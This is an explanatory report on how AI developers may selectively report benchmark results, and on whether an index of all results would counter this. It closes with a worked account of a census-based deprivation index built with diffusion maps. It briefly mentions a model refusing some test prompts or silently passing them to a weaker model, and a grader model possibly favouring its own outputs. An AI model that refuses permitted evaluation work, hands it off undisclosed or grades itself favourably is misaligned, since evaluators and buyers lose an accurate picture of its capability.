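# Indices built from all benchmark results as a guard against selective reporting by AI developers

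## How can a choice of benchmarks mislead, and what would an index of all results change?

AI developers publish some of their models' test results, usually in a table that compares a new model with a few rivals. Customers, investors and regulators use these tables to judge how capable a model is, and sometimes how safe. Because the developer chooses what goes into the table, it can include favourable results and leave out unfavourable ones. This selective reporting can mislead readers even when every number is correct. One proposed remedy is an index that includes all results according to a stated rule, so that nobody chooses which tests count.

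Most of the tests in these tables are benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare models. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines it as a dataset paired with a metric. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) includes a few example items. One from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, asks how far a boy runs in a week of sprints. Another, from the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, asks for a quiz about gigabytes that uses the word "pangolin" at least three times, which a program can check by counting. In the simplest case, the benchmark score is the percentage of items the model got right.

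Scores for many models on many benchmarks form a score matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Real score matrices have many empty cells. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected scores from release announcements, technical reports and public leaderboards. After they removed the models and benchmarks with the fewest scores, 84 models and 133 benchmarks remained, and only 2,604 of the 11,172 cells (23.3%) contained a score. Before this filtering, 7.6% of cells did.

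A composite index turns a row of the matrix into one number. The term comes from statistics about countries, where the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes an index of this kind as a set of individual indicators compiled on the basis of an underlying model. The simplest version is a weighted average:

index = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Here *s*₁ is the model's score on the first benchmark, *w*₁ is that benchmark's weight (how much it counts), and the weights add up to 1. For example, GLUE, an older suite of language tests, averages nine benchmarks with equal weights. The OECD handbook lists among the drawbacks of composite indices that the choice of indicators and weights can cause political dispute. An index of all results is meant to settle which benchmarks to include, but someone still has to set the weights.

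### Two true reports that contradict each other

Suppose that models A and B have both taken the same six benchmarks, each with scores from 0 to 100.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 65 |
| Model B | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

Suppose model A's developer publishes results on benchmarks 1 to 3, where A averages 80 and model B averages 65. B's developer publishes results on benchmarks 4 to 6, where B averages 65 and A averages 50. Every figure in both reports is true, but readers of the first will think A is 15 points ahead, and readers of the second will think B is. Across all six benchmarks, both models average 65.

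There are 20 ways to pick three benchmarks out of six. A leads in ten of them and B in the other ten, so an outsider who picked three at random would be equally likely to find either one ahead, while a developer who has seen the scores can always pick three that favor its own model. Such a selection can also look candid. If A's developer publishes benchmarks 1, 2 and 6, the report includes A's worst result, and A still leads by 70 to 65.

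The tie depends on weighting the benchmarks equally. If benchmark 1 counted twice, A would lead by 68.6 to 65. Despite the tie, A is the better choice for a buyer who only needs what benchmark 1 measures.

Real leaderboards behave similarly. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) recomputed the ranking of about 55 language models for every possible subset of the eight tasks in the SuperGLUE suite. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) tested a leaderboard of six benchmarks and 4,576 models. Dropping one benchmark moved the leader to fourth place, even though that benchmark ranks models almost exactly as another in the suite does (a rank correlation of 0.96). Most of the ranking held up, and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the change in first place matters because developers advertise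 it.

Sha and Zhao also drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks. The winner changed in 38% of the draws, and in 12% when the weights stayed close to equal. Overall, they found that the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights did, which is some reason to worry about selection first.

Developers can choose from many benchmarks. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveys 39 model releases by six large developers between October 2025 and October 2026. For coding alone, these releases reported results on 26 different public benchmarks. A developer could choose five of those 26 in 65,780 ways.

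### Four practices that are easy to confuse

Both developers in the example left out benchmarks. Other sciences call this kind of omission reporting bias, where the direction of a result influences whether it is reported. In principle, an index of all results would remove this bias completely, since restoring the three missing columns eliminates the 15-point lead. It is harder to establish how often AI developers leave out results in this way. Ho and colleagues tested for it statistically in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and found no significant evidence of it.

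A developer can also publish results for every benchmark but choose the best run or setting for each. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that the same model's score can change by 1 to 3 points between runs with the same prompts, and that changing the harness (the software that puts the questions and grades the answers) can shift it by more than 5. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will be about 3 points above the mean on average. A developer can even use different models for different benchmarks. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the Llama 4 team had done this.

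An index does little to correct for a developer's choice of test setting, because each cell of the matrix holds one score and whoever builds the index must decide which. When their sources disagreed, Zeng and Papailiopoulos preferred the figure from the developer's release announcement, and for each model they usually kept the setting the developer had put forward. These rules are reasonable for their purpose of predicting roughly how a model will score, but an index that used them would reproduce the developer's choice.

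Developers can also mislead by comparing their models with weak competitors. Stoltz and colleagues note that developers normally choose the competing models and often test them too, with as much or as little care as they like. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), McGreivy and Hakim examined 76 papers reporting that machine learning beat standard numerical methods at solving certain equations from physics. According to Stoltz and colleagues, 60 of the 76 understated how well the standard methods do. This makes a published win look too large, and McGreivy and Hakim rightly distinguish it from reporting bias, which keeps losses out of print. It is harder to do either when a comparison is broader. In feature selection, the branch of machine learning that decides which input variables to keep, *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026)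 reports that a new method's win rate falls as the number of datasets or competitors grows.

An index solves about half of this problem, because it covers every model with enough scores and so developers can't leave out strong rivals. But if a rival's only recorded score comes from a careless run by a competitor, the index will include that score.

Training towards a test is a different problem because it inflates the score itself. A model may have met the test questions in its training data, by accident or otherwise, or its developer may have drilled it on very similar ones. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on all similar items. Drilling can raise the model's accuracy on the benchmark without raising its accuracy on the wider class of items. An index only dilutes this effect. A gain of 12 points on one of six benchmarks raises an equal-weight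 average by 2 points, but if drilling adds 12 points on all six, the average rises by the full 12.

### The proposal and what it needs

The idea of using all the available data comes from research on social deprivation, where the choice of indicators is openly political because public agencies use deprivation indices to decide which neighbourhoods get money. Ghafourian, Brazil and Gross (2020), in *Mathematical construction of a low-bias high-resolution deprivation index for the United States*, argued that a complex index designed by experts invites accusations of partisan bias. They therefore built theirs from the whole 2010 US census, apart from the data on race, instead of selecting columns that seemed relevant. A similar index for AI would include every benchmark result and weight the results by a stated rule, so it would no longer matter which ones a developer put in its announcement.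 Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, have built something close to this from 5,371 developer-reported scores and compared it with a curated suite, a small set of benchmarks chosen by the maker of an index. They are mainly interested in the information that a curated suite discards, more than in exposing selective reporting by developers.

Whether the argument carries over from neighbourhoods to AI models depends on three conditions, which a census meets almost by default.

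An index of all results works only if the results exist. The census asked the whole country the same questions, so Ghafourian and colleagues had 1,385 numbers for each of 73,057 small areas, with gaps only in some southern states. But nobody runs every AI model on every benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention evaluations that cost thousands of dollars and take several days, and in Lin and Lin's matrix of 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks, only 10.3% of the cells have a score. Many of the gaps are innocent, since the benchmark may be newer than the model or now too easy to be worth running. The maker of the index must still either run each missing test or estimate the score, and an index that includes estimates is no longer built only from actual results.

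The index maker also needs access to the results. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, the scores in a release are a small fraction of the evaluations the developer ran while building the model. Many of the rest are routine checks on half-trained versions, which no one would expect the developer to publish. But an outsider can't tell a routine check from an embarrassing result for the finished model.

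The six-benchmark example is a favorable case. Each developer published its rival's scores next to its own, so the two competitors, despite their opposite interests, filled each other's gaps. Their reports together contain all twelve scores, and pooling them recovers the tie. If each developer published only its own model's scores, the available results would be 90, 80 and 70 for A and three scores of 65 for B. A plain average would then give A 80 and B 65. That is what A's developer wanted readers to believe, and publishing it as an index would make it look more authoritative. Statisticians describe such data as missing not at random, because whether a score is absent depends on what the score was.

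It seems rare for more than one party to report results for the same model on the same benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party.

Finally, the developer must not control the pool of benchmarks eligible to enter the index. An AI developer can publish a new benchmark or help someone else write one. Lin and Lin point out that under equal weights, repeated or closely related benchmarks gain influence as their number grows. If A's developer published two near-copies of benchmark 1, and the scores on each were again 90 for A and 65 for B, the average over eight benchmarks would be 71.25 for A and 65 for B.

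The choice of items within a benchmark can also mislead. Wohnig and colleagues imagine two equally able models, each of which solves half of all tasks of some kind. A test containing only tasks that the first model solves and the second fails would score them 100% and 0%. They also warn that benchmark makers and model makers may collude. An index that accepts every benchmark would include a test built this way.

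Someone still has to write a rule for which benchmarks are eligible, so an index of all results doesn't remove all of the choice it was meant to remove. It is still better than a press release in which a developer picks the results, as long as the people who write the rule do so before they know the scores and aren't selling a model of their own.

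## Do AI developers report the benchmarks that favour them?

AI developers probably do favour flattering benchmarks to some extent, but outsiders have little direct proof, because usually only the developer has the results it left out. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) and Wohnig and colleagues treat selective reporting as a known problem and don't try to measure it. Better evidence comes from developers' release tables, a case involving Meta, outsiders' reruns of the tests and one statistical study.

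### Two release tables from autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 40 rows of results, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports results on 14 benchmarks. Both use the same version of only three benchmarks: AutomationBench (business workflows), Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks done on a command line) and Humanity's Last Exam with tools (hard academic questions). Both also report FrontierCode and OSWorld, but in different versions, so those scores aren't comparable.

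When developers' reports have few benchmarks in common, each developer can include benchmarks that no other developer reports. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) pooled the benchmarks from five releases of early 2026 and kept only those cited in at least two. They assumed that a benchmark chosen independently by several developers was important evidence of capability. Applying the same rule to the two autumn tables would leave very few of their benchmarks.

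New models usually lead in their own developer's table. OpenAI gives a score for at least one other company's model in 27 of its 40 rows, and its new model, Astra, leads in 21 of these, ties in one and trails in five. Anthropic gives a competitor's score for 11 of its 14 benchmarks, and its newest models lead on ten of them. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats them on the other, AutomationBench. Selective reporting would produce win rates like these, but so would real progress, because each company compares its newest model with older ones.

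OpenAI's table includes five rows that Astra lost, so the company did not hide every defeat. Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. On the Intelligence Index, produced by the independent company Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61.2, below all three Claude models in the table. It lost the other three rows by 1.1 points or less.

The 13 rows without any competitor are harder to judge. They include both tests of long documents and five of the six tests of alignment, which measure whether a model acts as its users and developers want. OpenAI labels eight of its 40 rows as internal tests, which outsiders can't easily rerun. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues point out that Anthropic also built its own biology benchmark, BioMysteryBench, and used it to evaluate Claude Fable 5. Developers can also fund benchmarks that others write. *The Benchmark Trap* reports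 that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and agreed with its maker, Epoch AI, not to disclose the funding until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024.

Three scores in Fable 5.2's column belong to a different product, Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Vellum, an AI software company, the previous Mythos was identical to that generation's Fable model except for lighter safeguards, and only vetted organisations could use it. Anthropic labels the three scores clearly, but an ordinary customer who buys Fable 5.2 can't count on matching them.

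The shared benchmarks also allow a small check on whether developers understate their rivals.

| Benchmark | Model | OpenAI's figure (%) | Anthropic's figure (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutomationBench | GPT-6 Astra | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| AutomationBench | Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | GPT-6 Astra | 64.6 | 68.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.6 | 52.6 |
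| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | GPT-6 Astra | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0 | 65.6 |

The identical figures suggest that the companies copied some scores from each other. Where they differ on Astra, Anthropic gives OpenAI 3.5 points more than OpenAI gives itself. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Vellum reports that Anthropic's own figures were 24.7% for its older Fable 5 and 29.0% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's figures were lower for Fable 5 (21.4%) and higher for Opus 5 (30.0%). All these differences are within the standard error Vellum gives, 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, so neither company seems to have marked its rival down.

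### Benchmarks that disappear between releases

If a developer drops a benchmark as soon as its model falls behind, the benchmark should be missing from the developer's next results table. In June, R&D World (2026) compiled scores for Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from the companies' own documents. The last two columns of the table below show whether each benchmark reappeared in the autumn tables.

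| Benchmark in June | Mythos 5 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 58.6 | no | no |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | none | no | no |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 59.0 | 41.4 | no | no |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.5 | 52.2 | yes | yes |
| BrowseComp | 88.0 | 84.4 | yes | no |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0 | 78.7 | newer version | newer version |
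| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 83.4 | newer version | no |

OpenAI and Anthropic both dropped SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark on which Anthropic had led by almost 22 points. OpenAI had an obvious motive to drop it, but Anthropic had reason to keep it. OpenAI kept reporting Humanity's Last Exam with tools, although it was 12 points behind in June and still behind in September.

BrowseComp, a test of web search, looks a little more like selective reporting. OpenAI kept it, and its September table has Astra ahead of Opus 5 by 91.5% to 90.8%. Anthropic's November table has a different search test, WANDR, with no scores for competitors. But the leading models all score about 90% on BrowseComp, so it no longer separates them, which is a good enough reason to replace it. The comparison between Anthropic's June and November figures is also rough, because the June figures come from a system card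 (a long technical report) and the November table is on a product page. A benchmark missing from the page may still be in the newer card.

Benchmarks become less useful as leading models approach the maximum score, and several had already scored above 90 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists 11 commercial releases from April 2025 to March 2026, eight of which reported MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A few months later, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported neither MMLU nor the mathematics test MATH-500. The paper concludes that a missing score is often a deliberate choice and not evidence of weakness, though it warns that developers may also leave out benchmarks because of cost or marketing. Even when an omission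 isn't meant to hide a weak result, it can disadvantage other developers. Indian models had their best results on MMLU and MATH-500, and their developers could not compare them with the newest American models on those tests.

Faulty questions are another good reason to drop a benchmark. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in its own evaluations partly because the grading was unreliable. Wang and colleagues had an AI auditor examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it found major faults in 25.7% of them. But quality explains little about which benchmarks the two companies dropped between June and November. Both dropped SWE-bench Pro, where the auditor found major faults in 12% of the tasks, and kept Humanity's Last Exam, where it found them in 27% of the tasks it sampled.

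A university group or a small developer might well skip some benchmarks because of the cost. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues report that one run of nine models on nine benchmarks cost $40,000, and that testing GPT-6 Astra on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000. It's hard to believe that OpenAI or Anthropic would skip such tests to save the money. Some other results are missing because the benchmark has little relevance to the developer. For example, OpenAI reports how well Astra transcribes the sheet music of string quartets, but few people will suspect Anthropic of hiding a bad result if it leaves that test out.

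### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

The best-documented case involves developers choosing which version of a model to report. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by the votes of visitors, who see answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, showed that a few large developers could test many unreleased versions on the site in private and then publish only the score they liked. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4.

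Picking the best of several versions, like picking the best of several runs, can raise a score by luck alone. If all 27 versions were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring one would be about 20 points above the average. The lasting gain from luck would be smaller, because the effect fades as visitors keep voting on the published version. Some versions were presumably better than others, and choosing the best one is ordinary product development. But readers are misled when they see the winning score without knowing how many attempts preceded it.

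LMArena, which runs the site, replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading statements. It said any developer could submit models for testing before release, and that those who submitted fewer weren't being treated unfairly. This reply addresses the charge of favouritism better than it addresses the statistical point, which would hold even if every developer had tested 27 versions.

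Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025, and advertised a score that put its Maverick model second on LMArena. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. Meta's announcement called it experimental, but LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when it went through the same voting.

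Meta said that it routinely experimented with custom versions, and denied a separate accusation that it had trained the models on test questions. In the interview mentioned earlier, which Ars Technica covered in January 2026, Yann LeCun also said that the results "were fudged a little bit". *The Benchmark Trap* treats this as an admission of manipulation. LeCun's statement is strong evidence because he had worked at the company, but he didn't say how large the effect was.

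Meta's case shows that a large developer will select results when it can, but not that developers leave out benchmarks. An index of all results might even have made the problem worse, because it would probably have listed the scores of several versions in one row under the name Llama 4 Maverick.

### Developers' figures and outside reruns

An outsider who reruns a benchmark that a developer has reported can check whether the published score overstates the model's performance, but can't tell from the rerun which other benchmarks the developer ran and didn't report.

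*One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines this question for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can search them by meaning. The researchers ran each model on tasks from MTEB, the usual benchmark for such models, with many different wordings of the instructions. For most models, the developer's published score was above the median of these results. If developers had chosen their wording at random, only about half of the published scores would have been that high. The paper compares this to researchers trying several analyses and reporting the best one, but adds that developers needn't have meant to mislead anyone. A developer also knows which instructions its model was trained on, so its wording ought to beat a typical one. Published scores therefore reflect good conditions, which buyers may not have.

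Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite Google's first Gemini paper, which gave a score of 71.8% on MMLU where outside researchers measured 65.2% in 2023. A more recent gap is much larger. OpenAI gives Astra 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, while noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog, puts the outside measurement at 63%. OpenAI says in a footnote that it used its own harness and changed two settings to match real use better, and that the changes don't specifically target this benchmark. The footnote mentions the changes only for Astra, whose score appears next to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Astra would still lead comfortably with 63%, but OpenAI could hardly have said that it "saturates" the benchmark.

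Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations reported the same measurement, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. That alone doesn't show that developers inflate their scores, since an outside score can be the higher one. It's often hard to find out why two scores differ, because few of the test settings are reported. Where a developer and an outsider both reported a result, the developers supplied none of the basic settings that Reuel and colleagues looked for, such as the limit on the length of answers, and the outsiders supplied 16.6% of them.

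Scores from independent organisations aren't always more accurate than developers' own. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several of these organisations couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A low score might partly measure the weaker model. Developers also differ in how they run the same test. Lin and Lin checked the developer-reported scores in their collection and identified 38 benchmarks with conflicting test procedures.

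Developers often use a model to grade benchmark answers, and that model may favour its own. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-5.4 to grade both its own models and Claude on a health benchmark. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 for this bias on cybersecurity tasks by having Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers again. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.22 percentage points higher under its own grading and came first under both graders. This suggests that the bias is small, but it is only mild reassurance because health answers may leave more room for judgement than cybersecurity answers do.

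Independent checks are most common on the benchmarks that help developers least in selling their models. Reuel and colleagues found that scores reported only by the developer are most frequent for agentic benchmarks (15.1%), which test models on multi-step tasks, and very rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. Eight reports reran the competing models under one setup, and 22 copied at least some competitors' scores from other reports.

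### A test across many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for signs of selection in a large collection of scores. Their method estimates a model's general capability from its results on several benchmarks. If developers train for particular benchmarks, or advertise only the ones that favour them, their models should look more capable on benchmarks in announcements than on others.

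The researchers searched the blog posts, papers and videos of eight developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. They counted a benchmark as reported if at least one of the eight had ever published a score on it. Unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so they kept only benchmarks created in 2024 or later. This left nine reported benchmarks, which they compared with the ten unreported ones that had scores for the most models.

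They then estimated each model's capability twice, once from each set. To compare the two estimates, they needed a common scale. The method also estimates how hard each benchmark is, so if every developer had trained for a benchmark, it would simply look easy. They therefore put one benchmark, the anchor, in both sets and measured capability relative to it. They repeated this with each benchmark as the anchor and averaged the results. (The paper speaks of 20 anchors, although nine and ten make 19.)

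On average, models appeared 0.12 units more capable when measured on the benchmarks their developers reported. The paper describes this as a sixth of a year's progress, but at its estimate of 0.55 units a year, the difference is closer to a fifth of a year, or about two and a half months.

Chance could also produce a gap like this. To see how easily, Ho and colleagues randomly split the benchmarks into two equal sets, 100 times for each anchor, and measured the gap each time. The p-value is the share of random splits with a gap at least as large as the real one. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 across anchors and averaged 0.22. Researchers usually call a result significant only if the p-value is below 0.05, so Ho and colleagues concluded that they had no statistically significant evidence of developers training for benchmarks or reporting them strategically.

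This result doesn't rule out selective reporting, mainly because the test could only have detected a large effect. With 19 benchmarks, the gap varies a lot from one random split to another. If the random gaps roughly follow a bell curve, the real gap would have needed to reach about 0.19 to 0.26 units to be significant, depending on whether the test counts gaps in one direction or both. The ten best models in the same data are all within about 0.2 units of each other, so the test might have missed an advantage big enough to lift a model from tenth place to first. The study's best single estimate is still a small advantage for reported benchmarks.

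Another problem is that Ho and colleagues labelled whole benchmarks, but developers decide separately for each model which scores to publish. In the six-benchmark example from the previous section, one developer published scores on benchmarks 1 to 3 and the other on 4 to 6. All six count as reported under the labelling rule, so there would be no unreported benchmarks to compare them with, even though both developers had selected their results as favourably as they could.

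Many of the scores also came from Epoch AI's own test runs and other outside sources. If a developer left a poor score out of its announcement but Epoch AI measured it, the score would still be in the data and would lower the estimate for the reported set, so the test would not detect the omission. The test is better suited to finding out whether developers train for popular benchmarks. Because it averages over all models, it could also easily miss a habit of one company.

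Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the study and employed two of its five authors. The other three worked at Epoch AI. The code is public, so anyone can check the result.

GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images, provides some evidence in the developers' favour. Google's Gemini models did better on it than the method predicted, and several Claude models did worse. If Google were looking for flattering results, it should have advertised this one, but according to the paper's list, none of the eight developers, including Google, had reported it.

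A better test would label each score separately and, for every model, compare the developer's published results with outsiders' results on benchmarks the developer left out. Reuel and colleagues already record whether a score comes from the developer or from someone else, so it should be possible to try this on their collection. The hard part would be matching the two groups of benchmarks for age and difficulty, because a developer that drops old, easy tests would otherwise appear to be hiding its best scores.

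## How was a deprivation index built from a whole census?

A deprivation index ranks neighbourhoods by how much their residents lack. The official index for England, published by the housing ministry in *English indices of deprivation 2025* (2025), covers 33,755 neighbourhoods with about 1,500 residents each. The ministry defines poverty as lacking the money to meet one's needs and deprivation as lacking resources of any kind, so the index combines 55 indicators in seven groups. Income and employment have the largest weights (22.5% each), followed by education and health (13.5% each), and crime, access to housing and services, and the living environment (9.3% each). According to the Government Analysis Function's *Unlocking and updating deprivation insights*, the index is used in models for allocating public funding.

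Officials choose both the indicators and the weights. The 2025 edition has 20 indicators that the 2019 edition lacked. According to *Accredited official statistics*, a government guide to the index, the weights reflect the academic literature on poverty and the robustness of the indicators. These criteria are sensible, but other experts could apply them and choose different weights. Between the two editions, 592 neighbourhoods left the most deprived tenth, and the ministry warns that changes in its data, methods and boundaries may explain some of this movement.

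In California, a lot of money depends on such choices. The state's CalEnviroScreen tool combines 21 measures of pollution, health and social conditions into one score for each census tract (a small statistical area). The quarter of tracts with the highest scores count as disadvantaged. In *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool*, Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2023) estimated that this label roughly doubled a tract's funding, adding $2.08 billion over four years across 2,007 tracts. They found that 16% of all tracts could gain or lose the label under small, plausible changes to the model.

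One of these changes replaced the indicator for respiratory health. CalEnviroScreen uses emergency visits for asthma, which miss people with other lung problems and people who seldom use emergency rooms. When Huynh and colleagues used survey data on chronic lung disease instead, more tracts with many foreign-born residents got the label. They then searched for settings that would favour one US political party, and found that they could tilt the results towards it by up to 39%. They didn't accuse the state of doing this, but officials who pick indicators in good faith can't easily prove their good faith to someone whose neighbourhood has lost its funding.

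When Ghafourian and colleagues published their index in 2020, the United States had no national deprivation index, only local ones. They built theirs from the whole census instead of chosen indicators, and argued that even someone who understood the method in detail couldn't steer it to a particular result. There are several objections to that claim.

### From census counts to links between similar places

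The 2010 US census asked a few questions about age, sex, race, how the members of a household are related, and whether a home is owned, rented or vacant, but none about income or education. The published tables still have more than 8,500 columns for each tract, because they count many combinations of answers, such as men in a particular age group who live alone. Ghafourian and colleagues kept only the 1,385 columns that didn't involve race, as a precaution against racial bias. Their "complete dataset" therefore left out more than four fifths of the published columns, though all under that one simple rule.

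Tracts have about 1,200 to 8,000 residents, so raw counts would mostly show which tracts are large. The researchers therefore divided each count by the tract's population. A tract with 400 residents over age 80 out of 4,000 gets the same figure, 0.1, as one with 800 out of 8,000.

They next standardised each column, which means putting all columns on the same scale:

standardised value = (value − column mean) / column standard deviation

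The standard deviation measures how widely a column's values spread around their mean. If the mean share of people over 80 is 4% and the standard deviation is 3 points, a tract with 10% gets a value of 2. After this step, every column has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a column with a wide spread can't outweigh the others.

Each tract is now a list of 1,385 numbers, and the researchers measured how far apart two lists are with the Euclidean distance, which extends Pythagoras's theorem to more than two dimensions. They subtracted one list from the other column by column, squared the differences, added them up and took the square root. With only two columns, tracts at (1, 2) and (4, −2) would differ by 3 and 4, so their distance would be √(9 + 16) = 5. The similarity of two tracts is 1 divided by their distance, or 0.2 in this example, so tracts with nearly identical census results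 have a high similarity.

For each tract, the researchers then kept the nine strongest of these similarities and set the rest to zero, except where a similarity was among the other tract's nine strongest. The 73,057 tracts form about 2.7 billion pairs, and at most about 660,000 of them, or one in 4,000, keep a nonzero similarity.

The index draws on all the data but discards almost every comparison, because small distances are more trustworthy than large ones. *Study of the Diffusion Map Method in the Context of Social Science* (Beier, 2025) explains this with pictures of a number. A picture that is turned slightly stays close to the original, pixel by pixel. A picture that is turned upside down is about as far from the original as a picture of a different number would be, so the distance no longer shows that the two are related. A series of small turns still connects them, and a method that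 follows only short links can find that connection.

The same goes for neighbourhoods. A short distance between two retirement communities means they are alike. But a student district and a farming area differ in so many census columns that a researcher learns little from the exact distance between them, and it's better to look for the chain of intermediate places that connects them.

### How the network produces scores

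The surviving links form a network of tracts, and the method extracts scores from it using a random walk. At each step, a walker moves from one tract to a linked one, with a probability proportional to the similarity between the two. If a tract had three links, with similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the walker would take them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The method is called a diffusion map because the walker's probable location gradually spreads through the network.

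The random-walk Laplacian is a table that records these probabilities. It has a row and a column for every tract, with 1 wherever a tract meets itself, and minus the probability of a step from the row's tract to the column's tract everywhere else:

*L*ᵢᵢ = 1, and *L*ᵢⱼ = −*C*ᵢⱼ / (*C*ᵢ₁ + *C*ᵢ₂ + … + *C*ᵢₙ)

Here *C*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of tracts *i* and *j*, or zero if they have no link. Multiplying this table by a list of scores, one for each tract, gives the gap between each tract's score and the average score of its neighbours, where stronger links count for more. (Neighbours are tracts with similar census results, which may be thousands of miles apart.)

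An eigenvector is a list of scores, not all zero, for which this gap is the same multiple of the tract's own score everywhere:

own score − neighbours' average = λ × own score

The multiple λ is the eigenvalue. If it is close to zero, each tract's score is close to the average of its neighbours' scores, so the scores change gradually across the network. A large eigenvalue means that scores differ sharply between similar tracts, so they are not useful as an index.

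The smallest possible eigenvalue is zero. In a connected network, it belongs to the list that gives every tract the same score, so that list contains no information. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) gives the general rule that no eigenvalue is negative and each separate piece of the network adds one zero. The researchers therefore need enough links to keep the network in one piece. They then discard the single zero and take the eigenvectors with the smallest remaining eigenvalues.

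### Four places in a chain

Suppose there are only four places, P, Q, R and S. P is similar to Q, Q to R, and R to S, and these three links are equally strong. There are no other links. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue is 0.5, and its eigenvector gives the places these scores:

| Place | Score | Neighbours' average | Score minus average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
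| R | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| S | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Q's two neighbours are P, with a score of 1, and R, with −0.5. Their average is 0.25, which is 0.25 below Q's score of 0.5. This difference is half of Q's score, as an eigenvalue of 0.5 requires. In every row, the last column is half of the score.

The scores put the places in the order P, Q, R, S, although the only input was three links. Shuffling the list of places before the calculation would not change this order.

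The differences in score across links also show why. They are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and their squares add up to 1.5. Dividing that by the sum of the squared scores, with Q and R counted twice because each has two links, gives 1.5 / 3 = 0.5, which is again the eigenvalue. Swapping the scores of Q and R would raise the sum of squared differences to 5.5 and the ratio to 1.83. Of all lists of scores that average zero (again counting Q and R twice), the eigenvector has the lowest ratio, so it keeps linked places closest together.

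The calculation doesn't show what the order means. The scores −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 would satisfy the same equation, so even if the chain ran from rich to poor, someone would have to look at the places to learn which end was rich.

There are also other eigenvectors. *Bipartition of graphs based on the normalized cut and spectral methods* (2012) derives a formula for the eigenvalues of a chain of *n* places, 1 − cos(*k*π/(*n* − 1)) for *k* from 0 to *n* − 1. For four places, this gives 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. The eigenvector for 1.5 is 1, −0.5, −0.5, 1, which separates the two ends from the middle. But squaring each of the earlier scores, doubling the result and subtracting 1 gives these same scores, so they add no new information about the places. Beier found similar curved relationships between eigenvectors in real social data, and warns that researchers can mistake them for discoveries.

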